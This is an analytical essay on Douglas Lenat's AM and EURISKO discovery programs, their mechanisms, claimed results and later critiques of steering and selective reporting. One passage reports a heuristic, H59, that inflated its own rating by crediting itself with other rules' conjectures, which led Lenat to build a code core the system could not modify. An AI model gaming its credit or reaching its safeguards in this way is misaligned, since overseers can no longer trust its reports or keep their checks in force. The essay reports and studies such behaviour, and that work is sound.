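# Human guidance, selective reporting and the evidence for discovery in AM and EURISKO

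## How AM and EURISKO worked and what was claimed for them

AM and EURISKO are computer programs that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1970s and early 1980s to see whether a machine could come up with something worth studying, the part of research that comes before solving a problem. Both are discovery programs, meaning that they search for new concepts, conjectures or rules without being given a specific problem to solve. AM, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford University, worked in elementary mathematics. Its successor, EURISKO, applied the method to other fields and also looked for new rules of discovery. Lenat conceived EURISKO in 1976 and reported on it between 1982 and 1984. Writers on artificial intelligence often cite it as the first self-improving program, but whether it deserves that description depends on how it worked.

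Both programs run on heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, written as a condition and an action, that suggests what to try next or how to judge a result. In his doctoral thesis, *AM*, Lenat (1976) illustrates the idea by working backwards from the discovery of prime numbers. A prime has exactly two divisors, itself and 1, which is about as few as a number can have. Someone who knows about divisors and routinely looks at the inputs for which a function gives an extreme output will therefore find the primes. Routinely looking at the inverse of any interesting function leads, in turn, from multiplication to divisors. Tracing concepts back in this way eventually leads to very simple ones, such as the union of two sets or the equality of two things. The AM program works forwards, starting with these simple concepts and applying heuristics to find new ones.

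### What AM started with

Lenat gave AM 115 concepts, most of them from the theory of finite sets. Some were kinds of structure: sets, lists, ordered pairs, and bags, which are like sets except that the same element can occur more than once. Each main kind of structure had its own operations for inserting and deleting an element and for taking unions, intersections and differences. AM also had a test for equality. Other concepts were operations that make new operations. Compose chains two operations, Invert runs an operation backwards, Restrict narrows the inputs an operation accepts, and Coalesce uses the same input in two places, so that "multiply x by y" becomes "multiply x by x".

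AM had no numbers, no arithmetic and no notion of proof. Lenat aimed for roughly the concepts a four-year-old has, but he combined them with a sophisticated adult's heuristics, about 250 by the thesis's count.

Each concept was a record with about two dozen named fields, which Lenat called facets, such as Definitions, Algorithms, Examples, Generalizations and Specializations. One facet, Worth, rated the concept's usefulness from 0 to 1000. Most of the others started blank. AM only ever picked a facet of some concept and tried to fill it in or check it, creating new concepts in the process.

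### One turn of the loop

AM took its next step from an agenda, a ranked list of tasks such as "fill in examples of primes". Every task carried one or more reasons for doing it, and every reason had a rating from 0 to 1000. A single formula turned these into a priority:

priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000 × (0.2 A + 0.3 F + 0.5 C)

The Rs are the ratings of the reasons, and AM capped the first factor at 1. A is the worth of the kind of action (such as filling in or checking), F the worth of the facet and C the worth of the concept. Lenat works through the task of checking the examples of primes. Its four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, give a first factor of 0.648. The action is rated 100, the facet 700 and the concept 800, which gives a second factor of 630. Multiplying the two factors gives a priority of 408. Lenat said the formula was an ad hoc first guess, which he left unchanged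 because it worked. The reasons were English sentences. AM could print them and check whether two were identical, but it could not analyse them.

On each cycle, AM took the top task from its agenda and used the task's priority number to set a budget. The task got roughly a tenth of that number in seconds of processor time and half of it in memory cells. AM then gathered the heuristics that might apply from the task's concept and from more general concepts. It tested each heuristic's condition and, if the condition held, carried out the action. When the budget ran out, AM returned to the agenda, which by then usually had new tasks on it.

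An action could add an entry to a facet, put a new task on the agenda, or create a new concept. In Lenat's illustration, the task is to find examples of equal lists. One heuristic has AM compare randomly chosen pairs of lists, and only two of the 244 pairs it tries are equal. Another heuristic applies when a test has fewer than one success for every twenty failures. It adds the task "generalize this test" to the agenda. The reason attached to the task is that a slightly looser test might be more interesting, and the heuristic rates that reason at three times the ratio of failures to successes, which here is 363.

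AM made conjectures but could not prove anything. It looked for a pattern in one example, tested the pattern on all the other examples it had collected, and amended the conjecture if the only exceptions were extreme cases such as 0 and 1. A surprising pattern raised the Worth of the concepts involved. In one excerpt that Lenat prints, squaring a number with two divisors gave a number with three in every case AM tested, and the Worth of "numbers with two divisors" rose from 100 to 600.

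### From sets to primes

Lenat lists in order the 256 tasks of one run, which he describes as perhaps AM's best overall. The first forty were mostly to collect and check examples of sets, bags and lists and of the operations on them. Task 41 was to find examples of equality. Randomly chosen structures are almost never equal, so the rule about rare successes applied, and task 42 was to loosen the test for equality.

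*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes how AM changed a procedure for testing whether two sets are equal. The original procedure picked an element of the first set, checked that the second set contained it, removed it from both, and repeated until both sets were empty. AM's version skipped the check and removed any element from each set at each step. It answered yes if both sets ran out at the same time, so it tested whether the sets had the same number of elements rather than whether they were equal.

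AM reached numbers at task 44. Canonize, one of its starting concepts, takes a loose test and a strict test for comparing two things, and looks for a way to rewrite things so that any two that passed the loose test will also pass the strict one. With "same size" as the loose test and "equal" as the strict one, AM arrived at a rewriting that turns a structure into a bag of Ts, so that every set of three things becomes (T T T). These bags can represent the natural numbers, and the person at the terminal renamed them "Numbers".

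AM arrived at arithmetic by restricting its old operations to the new objects. Joining two bags of Ts is addition, and taking their difference is subtraction. Multiplication first appeared at task 57, when AM built an operation that replaces every element of one bag with a copy of a second bag and then combines the contents of all the copies into one bag. The result has as many elements as the product of the two original bags' sizes. Repeated addition later led to the same operation. Lenat counts four separate routes to multiplication, and AM raised the operation's Worth because they coincided.

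At task 90 AM inverted multiplication. The inverse gives, for any number, all the bags of numbers greater than 1 whose product is that number. For 12 these are (12), (2 6), (3 4) and (2 2 3). AM combined this inverse with a union operation to produce "Divisors" at task 144, and could then apply the rule about extreme outputs to it. At task 149 AM created four classes at once: the numbers with no divisors, with one, with two (the primes) and with three. It found no examples of the first class and only one of the second, the number 1, and lowered the Worth of both.

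This produced two well-known statements. AM restricted the inverse of multiplication to bags that contain only primes, and every number it tried, except 0 and 1, had exactly one such bag. The general statement is the unique factorization theorem, that every number above 1 is a product of primes in just one way. Similar steps with addition in place of multiplication led to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

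A typical run of AM took about 200 tasks and an hour of processor time, and ended with about 300 concepts. Lenat estimated that 25 of the new concepts were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 were losers. On these estimates, AM's hit rate (the share of new concepts judged useful) was about two in three if the acceptable concepts count as useful, and about one in seven if only the winners do.

### What EURISKO changed

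AM's results got worse the further it moved from its starting concepts. Lenat thought this happened because the program made new concepts but had great difficulty making new heuristics, so it was soon exploring number theory with rules he had written for sets. He built EURISKO to try to fix this.

Lenat describes theory formation as a cycle in which a researcher, human or machine, collects examples, looks for regularities in them, forms and tests hypotheses, and then defines new concepts that make the useful hypotheses shorter to state. AM did all of this. EURISKO added two rarer steps, making new heuristics and, rarer still, changing the notation in which the program stores its knowledge. Heuristics were supposed to guide these steps too.

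*EURISKO*, published the same year, describes the program itself. Each concept has a record called a unit, whose named fields are called slots (AM called them facets). Mathematical operations, types of weapon, kinds of slot and models of users all have units, and, most importantly, so does each heuristic. From 1976 Lenat had tried to get new heuristics by letting the old ones work on each other while each was still two large blocks of code, an IF and a THEN, some of them over a page long. The results were terrible. Over the following years he spread the same content across many smaller slots. A heuristic now had a quick test of whether it might be relevant, a slower test of whether it was, and separate slots for printing, making conjectures and defining new concepts. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3.

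Lenat's paper does not show a complete unit for a heuristic. It does show one for the energy gun, a weapon in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of futuristic ships. Some of its slots are these:

| Slot | Value | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | DefensiveWeaponType, OffensiveWeaponType, PhysGameObj | The classes that energy guns belong to |
| Generalizations | Anything, Weapon | More general concepts |
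| AttackInfo | EnergyGunAttackInfo | Another unit, with the tables for scoring hits |
| Worth | 100 (at first 500) | How useful energy guns are on a ship |
| MyWorth | 400 (at first 500) | How useful this unit has been to EURISKO |
| Rarity | 0.11, 1, 9 | Of nine weapons examined, one was an energy gun |
| MyCreator | DLenat | Who or what made the unit |
| MyTimeOfCreation | 4 June 1981, 16:19:46 | When |
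| MyModeOfCreation | EDIT NucMissile | How: by editing the unit for nuclear missiles |

Slots whose names begin with "My" describe the record itself, and the others describe the weapon. Worth fell from 500 to 100 because, in simulated battles, a ship could carry enough armour to make energy guns harmless, and ships that relied on them kept losing. MyWorth fell to 400 after EURISKO spent some time on analogies between energy guns and other weapons, with little result. The MyCreator slot, which here names Lenat, records either the person who typed the unit in or the heuristic that synthesized it, so in principle anyone with the files can tell which units a person made and which the program made.

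Heuristics are units, so other heuristics can operate on them. Lenat gives an example involving a heuristic labelled H12, which had a long record of use. Another heuristic recommends generalizing any operation that has often succeeded, and it added the task of generalizing H12 to an agenda. When EURISKO reached that task, a further heuristic selected the AND that joined the conditions in H12's quick relevance test and made a copy of H12 with OR instead. The copy passed the quick test much more often than H12 did but passed the slower test no more often, so it wasted time, and EURISKO deleted it. EURISKO also wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. It gave each only some chance of being followed while it tracked how well they did. One that survived was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's condition.

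Another change was that EURISKO had a separate agenda for each broad topic, such as number theory, games or device physics. It stayed with one topic for anything from minutes to (rarely) days of processor time. It could also split an overloaded slot into several more specific ones. When the Parts slot for computer chip designs grew to dozens or hundreds of entries, EURISKO replaced it with slots for gates, doped regions and so on.

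### What Lenat claimed

Lenat reports results in eight task domains: the design of Traveller fleets, elementary set theory and number theory, programming in the language Lisp, biological evolution, games in general, the design of three-dimensional computer chips, the discovery of heuristics that help to discover heuristics, and the discovery of new kinds of slot. The headline claims for the two programs were these:

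- AM started from sets and reached natural numbers, arithmetic and primes, and it conjectured unique factorization and Goldbach's conjecture. It found nothing new to mankind purely on its own, though it inspired some new mathematics about numbers with unusually many divisors.
- EURISKO designed the fleets that won the national Traveller tournaments of 1981 and 1982.
- In about 500 hours on mathematics, EURISKO considered a thousand further concepts, of which 200 proved interesting. Among those were 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot.
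- In chip design it produced a simple three-dimensional device that computes two logical functions, NAND and OR, at the same time.
- In Lisp programming it exposed a small bug in the language system it ran on, which made one of the tests for equality needlessly slow.
- More generally, Lenat held that a discovery program should use the same methods in several domains and should make at least a few useful discoveries that are new to mankind. AM did not do well on these criteria, he wrote, and EURISKO met them.

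### In what sense EURISKO improved itself

While it ran, EURISKO added, deleted and re-rated its own heuristics. It also added new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics by Lenat's count. This is self-improvement, though in a narrow sense, because what the program found could change how it searched later.

EURISKO also occasionally improved its own code. Lisp has a fast test, EQ, for whether two things are the same object, and a slower one, EQUAL, for whether they have the same contents. Once EURISKO had recorded that EQ is the stricter test, it went through parts of its code replacing one with the other. Most changes from EQ to EQUAL were useless and most changes from EQUAL to EQ introduced bugs, but a few made the code better. Only about half of EURISKO's functions had units describing them, so it could not edit the rest this way.

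EURISKO's main control loop chose a topic, then a task within the topic, then a heuristic for the task. Lenat had stored this loop as units so that the program could rewrite it, but he reports that letting it do so always resulted in bugs. The units were useful for other purposes, such as explaining to a user what the program was doing and catching infinite loops. EURISKO's control was not completely fixed, because the program could choose, and sometimes put together, the procedure by which it applied heuristics to a given task. But Lenat's account describes no case in which it successfully redesigned the main loop.

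Lenat also had to restrict the heuristics' access to EURISKO's code. H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO synthesized, quickly rose to a Worth of 999 or close to it, and at first nobody could see why. Whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the heuristics could reach all of the program's code, including any safeguard Lenat added, he eventually set aside a small protected core that the rest of the system could not modify.

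### Four explanations of the results

There are four competing explanations of what AM and EURISKO achieved. One, which is broadly Lenat's own, is that they made genuine discoveries. On this view, the heuristics guided a search through an enormous number of possibilities to concepts and designs that nobody had put into the programs.

Steering means human choices, made before or during a run, that change what the program finds. Deleting a bad rule and raising the rating of a good one are both steering. If there was a lot of steering, some of the judgement that readers attribute to the program was Lenat's. The natural check is an unattended run, which starts from a fixed state and continues to its end without anyone editing, rewarding or removing anything.

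Alternatively, the notation may have made good results easy to find. If useful concepts are short expressions in the language a program manipulates, even fairly blind changes to old concepts will often yield useful new ones, so a high success rate is weak evidence that the heuristics are good. An ablation, which removes or scrambles one part of a system, such as its heuristics, can help show how much of the result depended on that part.

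The last explanation is mainly about how the results were reported and read. Selective reporting means publishing the successful runs, domains or outputs without saying how many attempts they were chosen from. Over-reading means crediting a program with an idea that the human reader supplied when interpreting its output. For example, a person who sees bags of Ts and types "Numbers" knows a great deal about numbers that the bags don't contain. Evidence beyond the reports has to come from a rebuild, which is a new program written from the published description, or a rerun, which executes the original code.

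All four explanations can be partly true, even of a single result. A program might make a real discovery in a notation that suited the subject, while a person pruned its rules every morning. Its author might then publish that run and leave out the others. How much each explanation contributes can also differ between AM and EURISKO, and between EURISKO's domains.

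## The view that the programs made real discoveries

Lenat's case for his programs starts from the worry that AM's heuristics might already have contained the mathematics it seemed to discover. The heuristics all looked obvious and general, but people's sense of what is worth trying in mathematics comes partly from the mathematics they already know. Lenat strongly believed that AM was not just reproducing what he had put in, and he presented EURISKO as a good test of whether general heuristics could lead to discoveries.

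### Two tests for a discovery program

Both goals he set for discovery programs in 1983 bear on this worry. If the same methods have to work in several domains, rules that look general but really encode number theory will fail, because they should be no help in designing warships. And if some of the results have to be "genuinely new (to mankind)", the author cannot have planted them, because nobody knew them beforehand.

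AM did poorly because it worked in a field that mathematicians had explored for millennia. EURISKO did better, but Lenat names only two of its eight domains, Traveller and chip design, as areas where it found both valuable concepts and useful new heuristics. In mathematics, EURISKO largely repeated AM's results and found no powerful new heuristics specific to sets or numbers.

One argument, even for AM, is that the answers were not already in the rules. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1980) gives the example of the heuristic that uses the same input twice. It turns multiplication into squaring and addition into doubling, but applied to union or intersection it returns the same set, and applied to subtraction it always gives zero. The heuristic about extreme outputs that led to primes also leads to disjoint sets (pairs of sets with nothing in common) and, when applied to people and their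 jobs, picks out the unemployed.

Lenat reported that each of AM's discoveries relied on more than 30 heuristics, and that almost every heuristic was used in dozens of discoveries. He granted that because the heuristics led to the discoveries, they must in some sense encode them, but he said the encoding was neither conscious nor obvious.

He also warned against judging the difficulty of a discovery in hindsight. It is easy to trace primes back to multiplication but much harder to work forwards, because every concept leads in many directions, most of them dull. For this reason, "Compose two operations and study the result" is useless advice. AM's version of that rule applied only when both operations had a high Worth, the outputs of the first overlapped heavily with the inputs of the second, and a further condition was met. If the view is right, AM succeeded because conditions like these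 guided its search.

The reuse figures are good evidence against the suspicion that Lenat wrote one rule for each result. They are weaker evidence against the suspicion that he adjusted the whole collection until it reached arithmetic, because rules chosen that way could also be heavily reused. Lenat and two other AI researchers, W. W. Bledsoe and Herbert Simon, condensed most of AM's 243 heuristics into fifty, and EURISKO found many of the same things with these. This slightly weakens the second suspicion, because fifty general rules leave less room than 243 for building in the answers, but the three researchers already knew what AM had found when they condensed its rules.

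### Results that surprised their programmer

Several times, Lenat did not recognise a result when it appeared, though he should have if he had planted it. For example, when EURISKO tried putting Lisp's fast equality test in front of its slow one, he did not expect the change to save time, but it did.

In one simulated Traveller battle, an otherwise awful fleet included a lifeboat that was tiny, unarmoured and very agile. The other side destroyed every other ship but could not hit the lifeboat, so it could never finish the battle. "Include one such ship in your fleet" became a design rule. A more general rule then led EURISKO to look for a ship that could destroy a lifeboat. It found one with no armour, the slowest possible engines, the largest possible guidance computer and a single huge accelerator weapon. Players usually ignored this weapon because it did nothing to armoured ships, but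 it was very easy to aim. Lenat does not make clear whether he or the program first recognised the lifeboat's value. He wrote that EURISKO came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them, and that he recognised the rest.

Perhaps the best example contradicted Lenat's own opinion. He had designed EURISKO on the principle that rules about rules need no category of their own, but the program defined one, and kept it after detecting that these rules take much longer to run on other rules than on ordinary concepts. Lenat introduces the episode with the words "Unfortunately for my philosophy". In hindsight he could see that the runs take longer because testing a rule may require making and testing a dozen ordinary concepts.

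Surprise is limited as evidence, because failures can be just as surprising. Lenat was excited about H59 until he realized that it was being credited with other rules' conjectures. Another heuristic said to eliminate all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible, and it was one of the first that EURISKO chose to eliminate. Random changes to a program would also produce unforeseen results. The useful cases are those that could be confirmed without relying on Lenat's reaction, such as by timing the equality test or running the lifeboat in the battle simulator.

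### Rules that outlasted the problem

The argument from transfer relies on a change to the Traveller rules. After EURISKO's first tournament win, the organisers removed the features it had exploited, and many of its best designs became illegal or useless. Lenat reports that most of the general heuristics EURISKO had formed about the game remained valid.

His example is a rule that the right choice in fleet design is almost always close to an extreme but not at it. The 1981 fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100, and the agility of its main ships was just above the minimum. In 1982 EURISKO used the same rule to quickly design a ship with practically no defence, which filled a key role in the new fleet. The two fleets were otherwise very different, the first mostly slow, heavily armoured ships and the second mostly fast ships with no armour. A program that had only stored a winning design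 could not have produced the second fleet, so EURISKO does seem to have learned something more general about the game.

It is hard to say how much the rule contributed to the 1982 fleet. It does not specify which extreme to approach, so the choice between heavy armour and almost none must have had another basis. Most of the 1982 ships had no armour at all, which is the extreme itself rather than something close to it. Lenat reports no attempt to design the 1982 fleet without the rule, which would have been the natural comparison. The rule was also carried over only from one year's version of a game to the next.

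There is some evidence of wider transfer. EURISKO had a few general strategies for games, such as the feint, the pin and the trap. These came from someone who was thinking of chess and bridge and did not know the rules of Go. EURISKO found specialised versions of them for Go, although it never played the game very well.

In a simulation of biological evolution, EURISKO looked for traits that tended to change together whenever an animal improved, then made joint changes to them more likely. For instance, animals that became worse at fighting did better if they also became more sensitive to nearby predators. Lenat writes that the simulated species hardly progressed with random mutations but progressed quickly when heuristics guided them. This comparison is close to an ablation, the sort of evidence that would most strengthen this view, but he gives no figures for either condition in the 1983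 paper.

### Failures that Lenat reported

Lenat also published a lot that made his programs look worse, which gives readers a reason to trust him. He credited about 60% of the 1981 tournament win to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and added that neither could have won alone. He said that EURISKO had found loopholes in the game rather than deep principles of naval design. In Traveller, for example, a hit on the crew cuts it to the next power of ten below its current size. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

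He wrote that "little significance can be attached" to AM's discovery of arithmetic, because AM started with the concept of a bag, which is the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic. Looking back, he thought AM's success seemed much more like a fluke, because Lisp happens to suit mathematics so well. He also admitted that his explanation of why his programs had worked in some fields and failed in others was circular, since he had drawn it from those same successes and failures, and only new work could test it.

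These admissions make outright invention less likely, since someone trying to oversell a program would have had little reason to print them. But many of the admitted failures also fit Lenat's account, in which AM's weaknesses explain why he built EURISKO and EURISKO's early troubles explain why its later notation worked. He also gives no method for the 60/40 split, so it is best read as an honest guess, and he could have misjudged how much of the work was his own.

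### How EURISKO became the standard example

The story soon reached people outside the field. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, an article by the journalist George Johnson published by the Alicia Patterson Foundation, describes a fleet built on principles that EURISKO "discovered itself", with some help from its inventor. Johnson was fairly careful in writing that the program arguably had the rudiments of an ability to learn from experience.

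EURISKO's reputation among writers on machine intelligence owes a lot to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the future of AI. Yudkowsky (1999), in *EURISKO article obtained*, called the program the "current record holder in seed AI", meaning AI that starts small and improves itself, and said it had held the record since 1982. He had not seen the source code, and he had relied on secondhand accounts until he obtained Lenat's 1982 journal paper, *The Nature of Heuristics*, shortly before. Lenat wrote in 1983 that his earlier papers in that series had given little attention to EURISKO's architecture or results, so Yudkowsky ranked the program before he had read a detailed description of it.

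The claim reached a larger audience in late 2008, during a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself explosively, or "go foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the posts as a book. In one post, *Recursion, Magic* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that, to the best of his "inexhaustive knowledge", EURISKO "may still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built". He thought that EURISKO was in one sense more recursive than humans or natural selection, because its rules for changing rules could also change themselves.

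Yudkowsky used EURISKO as an example of self-improvement that stopped. Its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements, and it "ran out of steam" even though Lenat helped to prune its heuristics. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search.

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation. Lenat had concluded that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little, so he had moved on to Cyc, a project to enter a vast amount of everyday knowledge by hand. Hanson found this plausible and argued that anyone who thought Lenat had built the best AI ever should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it. Yudkowsky replied with a list of his own earlier essays.

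Yudkowsky and Hanson both assumed that EURISKO's achievements were real and argued about why they had ended. Yudkowsky's post linked to Johnson's article and drew on Lenat's account of how hard it had been to find a workable notation for heuristics. Hanson cited what Lenat and a colleague wrote about Cyc in 1993. Neither reported having seen EURISKO run. Those who had seen it were Lenat, his collaborators and, by his account, outside experts who came to watch and work with it.

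*Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) appeared a few months later on LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of these exchanges, and questioned whether the program's results were real. Its writer had read one introductory paper by Lenat, which did not make clear how the program worked, could not find the detailed paper, and knew of nobody who had confirmed the results. The post asks, "What if it was a gigantic case of Clever Hans?", referring to the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it. After another reader put the detailed papers online, one commenter spent half an hour on them and could not make out the main loop.

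Other commenters were more worried that the proposal might succeed. One was glad that the source code remained unpublished. Yudkowsky described EURISKO as a first step on a path of careless self-modification that would lead to disaster if anyone followed it far enough. He added that EURISKO itself had not gone nearly that far.

The current LessWrong entry, edited by Alex_Altair, Dixon-Luinenburg and cubefox among others, makes a more modest claim. It calls EURISKO "one of the first recursively self-improving systems" and says it has had "legendary status". It adds that Lenat removed errors and unpromising heuristics in the mornings and sometimes added new heuristics, and that the source code has been found in Stanford's archives.

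These later writers show how widely people have believed Lenat, but they add almost no evidence to his. Their praise is also mostly for EURISKO's design, in which rules could rewrite rules, and a program with that design could still discover very little.

### What the view has to show

The programs could have made real discoveries even if Lenat guided them. Scientists often get help, and a discovery that was 40% EURISKO's would still be remarkable for a program of 1981. For the view to hold, though, EURISKO must have made some of the judgements about what was worth keeping. The discoveries were Lenat's if the program only supplied variations and he picked the good ones.

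The results therefore have to meet three conditions. They must still have value after subtracting what Lenat did during the runs. The heuristics must do clearly better than blind changes made in the same notation. And there must be more successes than one would expect given how many runs, designs and domains Lenat tried. Lenat's two tests check none of these conditions, and a patient person sorting through random designs in several little-explored fields could eventually pass both.

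## The view that the published account did not match the program

To check whether AM's heuristics did better than blind changes, one has to know what the heuristics were. Most people outside Lenat's circle could learn this only from his thesis, whose appendix lists the rules in English. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: a case study in AI methodology*, read the thesis closely and concluded that it could not accurately describe the program that produced the results. They agreed that AM's performance was impressive but complained that the techniques behind it were obscure.

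The two researchers issued their critique in 1981 as a report from the University of Kent, and Lenat answered it that year in a message over ARPAnet, the research network that preceded the internet. He also drafted a reply that survives in the archive of Stanford's AI laboratory, in a file dated 29 October 1982. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the critique in August 1984, followed in the same issue by a paper by Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown.

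### The general charge

Ritchie and Hanna borrowed a phrase from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who called a common style of research "look-ma-no-hands". In this style, a researcher writes a large, complex program, gets one or two impressive printouts from it, and publishes papers announcing the achievement. Other researchers learn no principles from this and have nothing to build on.

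By the early 1980s, researchers usually explained the principles behind their programs. Ritchie and Hanna thought this had created a less obvious problem, because the written theory sometimes did not match the program in detail and the writer avoided drawing attention to the gap, or even concealed it. Readers then treated the program's success as support for the theory and did not examine it in any other way.

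AM's success supports Lenat's theory of discovery only if AM worked in the way the theory describes. If some undescribed piece of code took the crucial step towards numbers, AM would still have reached arithmetic and every printout in the thesis would be genuine, but the result would not be evidence that general heuristics can find arithmetic. The charge therefore doesn't require anyone to have faked anything.

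In his 1982 draft, Lenat strongly agreed with this moral but wished the critics had picked someone else's program to dissect. He was uneasy about defending a seven-year-old thesis program whose code now sent "shivers" down his spine. He promised to settle most of the detailed questions and most of the broader ones, but said he would "not at all tackle" the plea for better reporting standards. The draft ends after the detailed questions.

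### Reading the thesis against itself

Ritchie and Hanna did not have AM's code. They looked for places where parts of the thesis did not fit together, or where the program must have needed something Lenat had not described, and they tried to work out what the program had really done. Lenat's draft goes through their points page by page. He wrote that all of one six-page stretch was "exactly right".

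The critics could not tell how the Lisp program stored or used the rules that suggest new tasks. Lenat replied that AM kept them in one big list and ran all of them whenever the priority of the top task on the agenda fell below a slowly varying threshold. He had moved the rules around from month to month while developing the program.

The critics also noticed that AM's rules for judging how interesting a concept is were really rules for filling in its Worth, and said Lenat should have stored them that way. He agreed and said he wished he had thought of it. He also conceded that some headings in the appendix were wrong. For example, he had listed certain rules as ways to fill in the concept Coalesce, but the program attached them to that concept's examples.

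Rules whose conditions began "After trying to..." were also puzzling. A condition is supposed to test the current state of the program, so it was unclear how it could refer to what other rules had already tried. Lenat explained that AM gathered the rules for a task, ran them in order, and then ran them all a second time. AM also kept a detailed record of its work on the task, so a rule could check whether any other rule had found something.

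Lenat argued that the thesis can't have been too sloppy if its two critics could work out the right answer in each case. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the thesis was unintelligible, and the critics' success without the code is good evidence that it contained much of the design. But they did not know their guesses were right until Lenat told them. Anyone rebuilding AM from the thesis would have had to make the same guesses and, if the new program failed, would not have known whether a guess or the theory was wrong. The defence also works only for problems that a reader can solve by reasoning. A reader can easily correct a misfiled heading but may have no clue to what a missing rule was.

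### Whether AM had 243 rules or 150

The biggest discrepancy Lenat conceded was in the number of rules. The appendix lists 243, but in the draft he wrote that AM had about 150 in the sense that Ritchie and Hanna meant, some of them very big. Three rules for producing examples of a concept might work together, so he had coded them as one moderately large lump and then listed them separately in the appendix.

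He gave no breakdown, but the example allows a rough estimate. If every lump combined three rules, reducing 243 rules to 150 would take about 46 lumps, containing about 140 of the listed rules. More than half of the heuristics in the appendix would then have existed in the program only as parts of lumps. Bigger lumps would reduce that share, but not much below two-fifths.

Whether the rules were separate matters more than their exact number. Lenat wrote in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, an early conference paper, that the 250 heuristics "communicate via an agenda mechanism". This suggests that they were independent and affected each other only by proposing tasks. Rules within a single block of code, by contrast, can affect each other directly, and the programmer fixes the order in which they act.

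Merging rules makes some of Lenat's evidence harder to interpret. His figures for how often AM reused its heuristics depend on how one counts. If three merged rules run together and only one does anything useful, that could count as one use or three. Merged rules are also harder to remove one at a time, as a proper ablation of the heuristics would require.

The merging also caused an argument about control, the part of the program that decides what to do next. Miller (1982), in *Analogy and Mathematical Reasoning*, a survey written as a University of Edinburgh thesis, compared the critique with Lenat's 1981 message. Lenat seemed to concede that some of the listed rules were a commentary on code that combined several of them, but then wrote that AM's control mechanism was exactly as his own thesis described, with no hidden subtleties. Miller thought these statements were incompatible.

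Lenat took the same position in the 1982 draft but explained it better. He said the control code was simple and the complications were all inside the rules, which he had not described in enough detail. This removes the outright contradiction, because a simple loop can run very complicated rules, but it doesn't fully answer Miller. If three rules share a block of code, whatever decides which of them acts first is a form of control, even if it sits outside the main loop. The second pass through the rules is also part of control, and Miller's fairly detailed summary of how AM carried out a task does not mention it.

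In this explanation, Lenat also concedes more than he seems to have noticed, because he places the gaps in the rules, which on his own theory made AM's discoveries. As Miller pointed out, if the control loop is very simple, all of the program's complex behaviour has to come from the heuristics and the starting data. Gaps in the rules are therefore more serious than an error in the description of the loop, which might have been minor.

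Miller also found that the rules in the appendix did several jobs. Slightly over 30 created new concepts, and about a quarter mainly directed AM's attention, for instance by judging which concepts were interesting. Many others dealt with details such as how to take apart a recursive definition or a list. He objected to calling all of these heuristics. In most AI programs of the time, a heuristic helped choose among possible moves. Most of AM's rules supplied the moves, and AM chose among them by doing the task with the highest rating. A count of 243 heuristics therefore overstates how much guidance AM had about where to look, even if Lenat coded each one separately.

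### What Lenat meant by a hack

In his thesis, Lenat called some parts of the program "hacks". Programmers use the word for quick fixes that get something working, so readers could easily think he had added special code to help AM reach particular results. Ritchie and Hanna listed several obscurities of this kind.

Lenat answered that a "hack" was a piece of knowledge about how to write code in Interlisp, the version of Lisp he was using. He wrote that none of this knowledge was "in any way specific to math or to AM's behavior", and he called "hack" an unfortunate choice of term.

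But he wrote that the obscurities were "at the heart of why and how AM worked". He had begun AM as a thesis on automatic programming, the study of programs that write other programs, under his adviser Cordell Green, who worked in that field. A fundamental source of AM's power was that it wrote tiny Lisp programs and tested them to see what they did. He referred readers to papers he had written in 1975 for an explanation of how this worked.

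Lenat's reply is probably the strongest support for the critics in the exchange. They had complained that an important part of the method was obscure, and he replied that that part was one of the main reasons the program worked. In his thesis, Lenat had presented AM mainly as a search guided by heuristics, but in his 1983 paper on EURISKO he described AM as "in essence" an automatic programming system.

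Lenat's definition of a hack rules out the most damaging possibility, that he wrote code to produce primes or arithmetic on demand. The critics had to take his word for this because they could not look at the code. But even code with no mathematics in it can greatly affect which mathematics a program finds, because it determines which definitions the program can easily build and change.

### Heuristics missing from the list

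Lenat and Brown called a large body of heuristics AM's "source of power" in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. If they were right, a heuristic missing from the published list is a more serious problem than a misfiled one. If AM took a step that none of the listed rules would produce, it must have used an unlisted rule.

Miller found an apparent example in task 29 of the run that Lenat prints. AM checked its examples of set union, the operation that combines the elements of two sets, and found that the result was often equal to one of the original sets. This happens exactly when one set contains the other. For example, the union of {a} and {a, b} is {a, b}. From this observation AM defined the concept of a superset, a set that contains another. Miller describes this concept as crucial to AM's later development. He searched the appendix for a heuristic that would make AM detect the pattern,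 but could not find one.

How much credit AM deserves for supersets depends on what the missing rule was. It could have taken any of these forms:

- For any operation, compare the output with each of the inputs and report it if they often match.
- For any operation on two sets, check whether the result is one of the two sets.
- When checking unions, look for pairs in which one set contains the other.

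If AM used the most general version of the rule, it found supersets by applying that rule to an operation where it happened to work. The same rule would later have led it to other facts, such as that adding 0 or multiplying by 1 leaves a number unchanged. If AM used the version about unions, Lenat had more or less given it the answer. The printed run would show the same line in either case.

A missing rule can therefore matter much more than its share of the list suggests. A discovery is a chain of steps, and if the step containing the idea was left out of the list, the 242 general rules don't make the discovery general. The omission also leads readers to overestimate the listed rules, because they see a concept in the output and sensible, general heuristics in the appendix, and naturally assume that the heuristics produced the concept.

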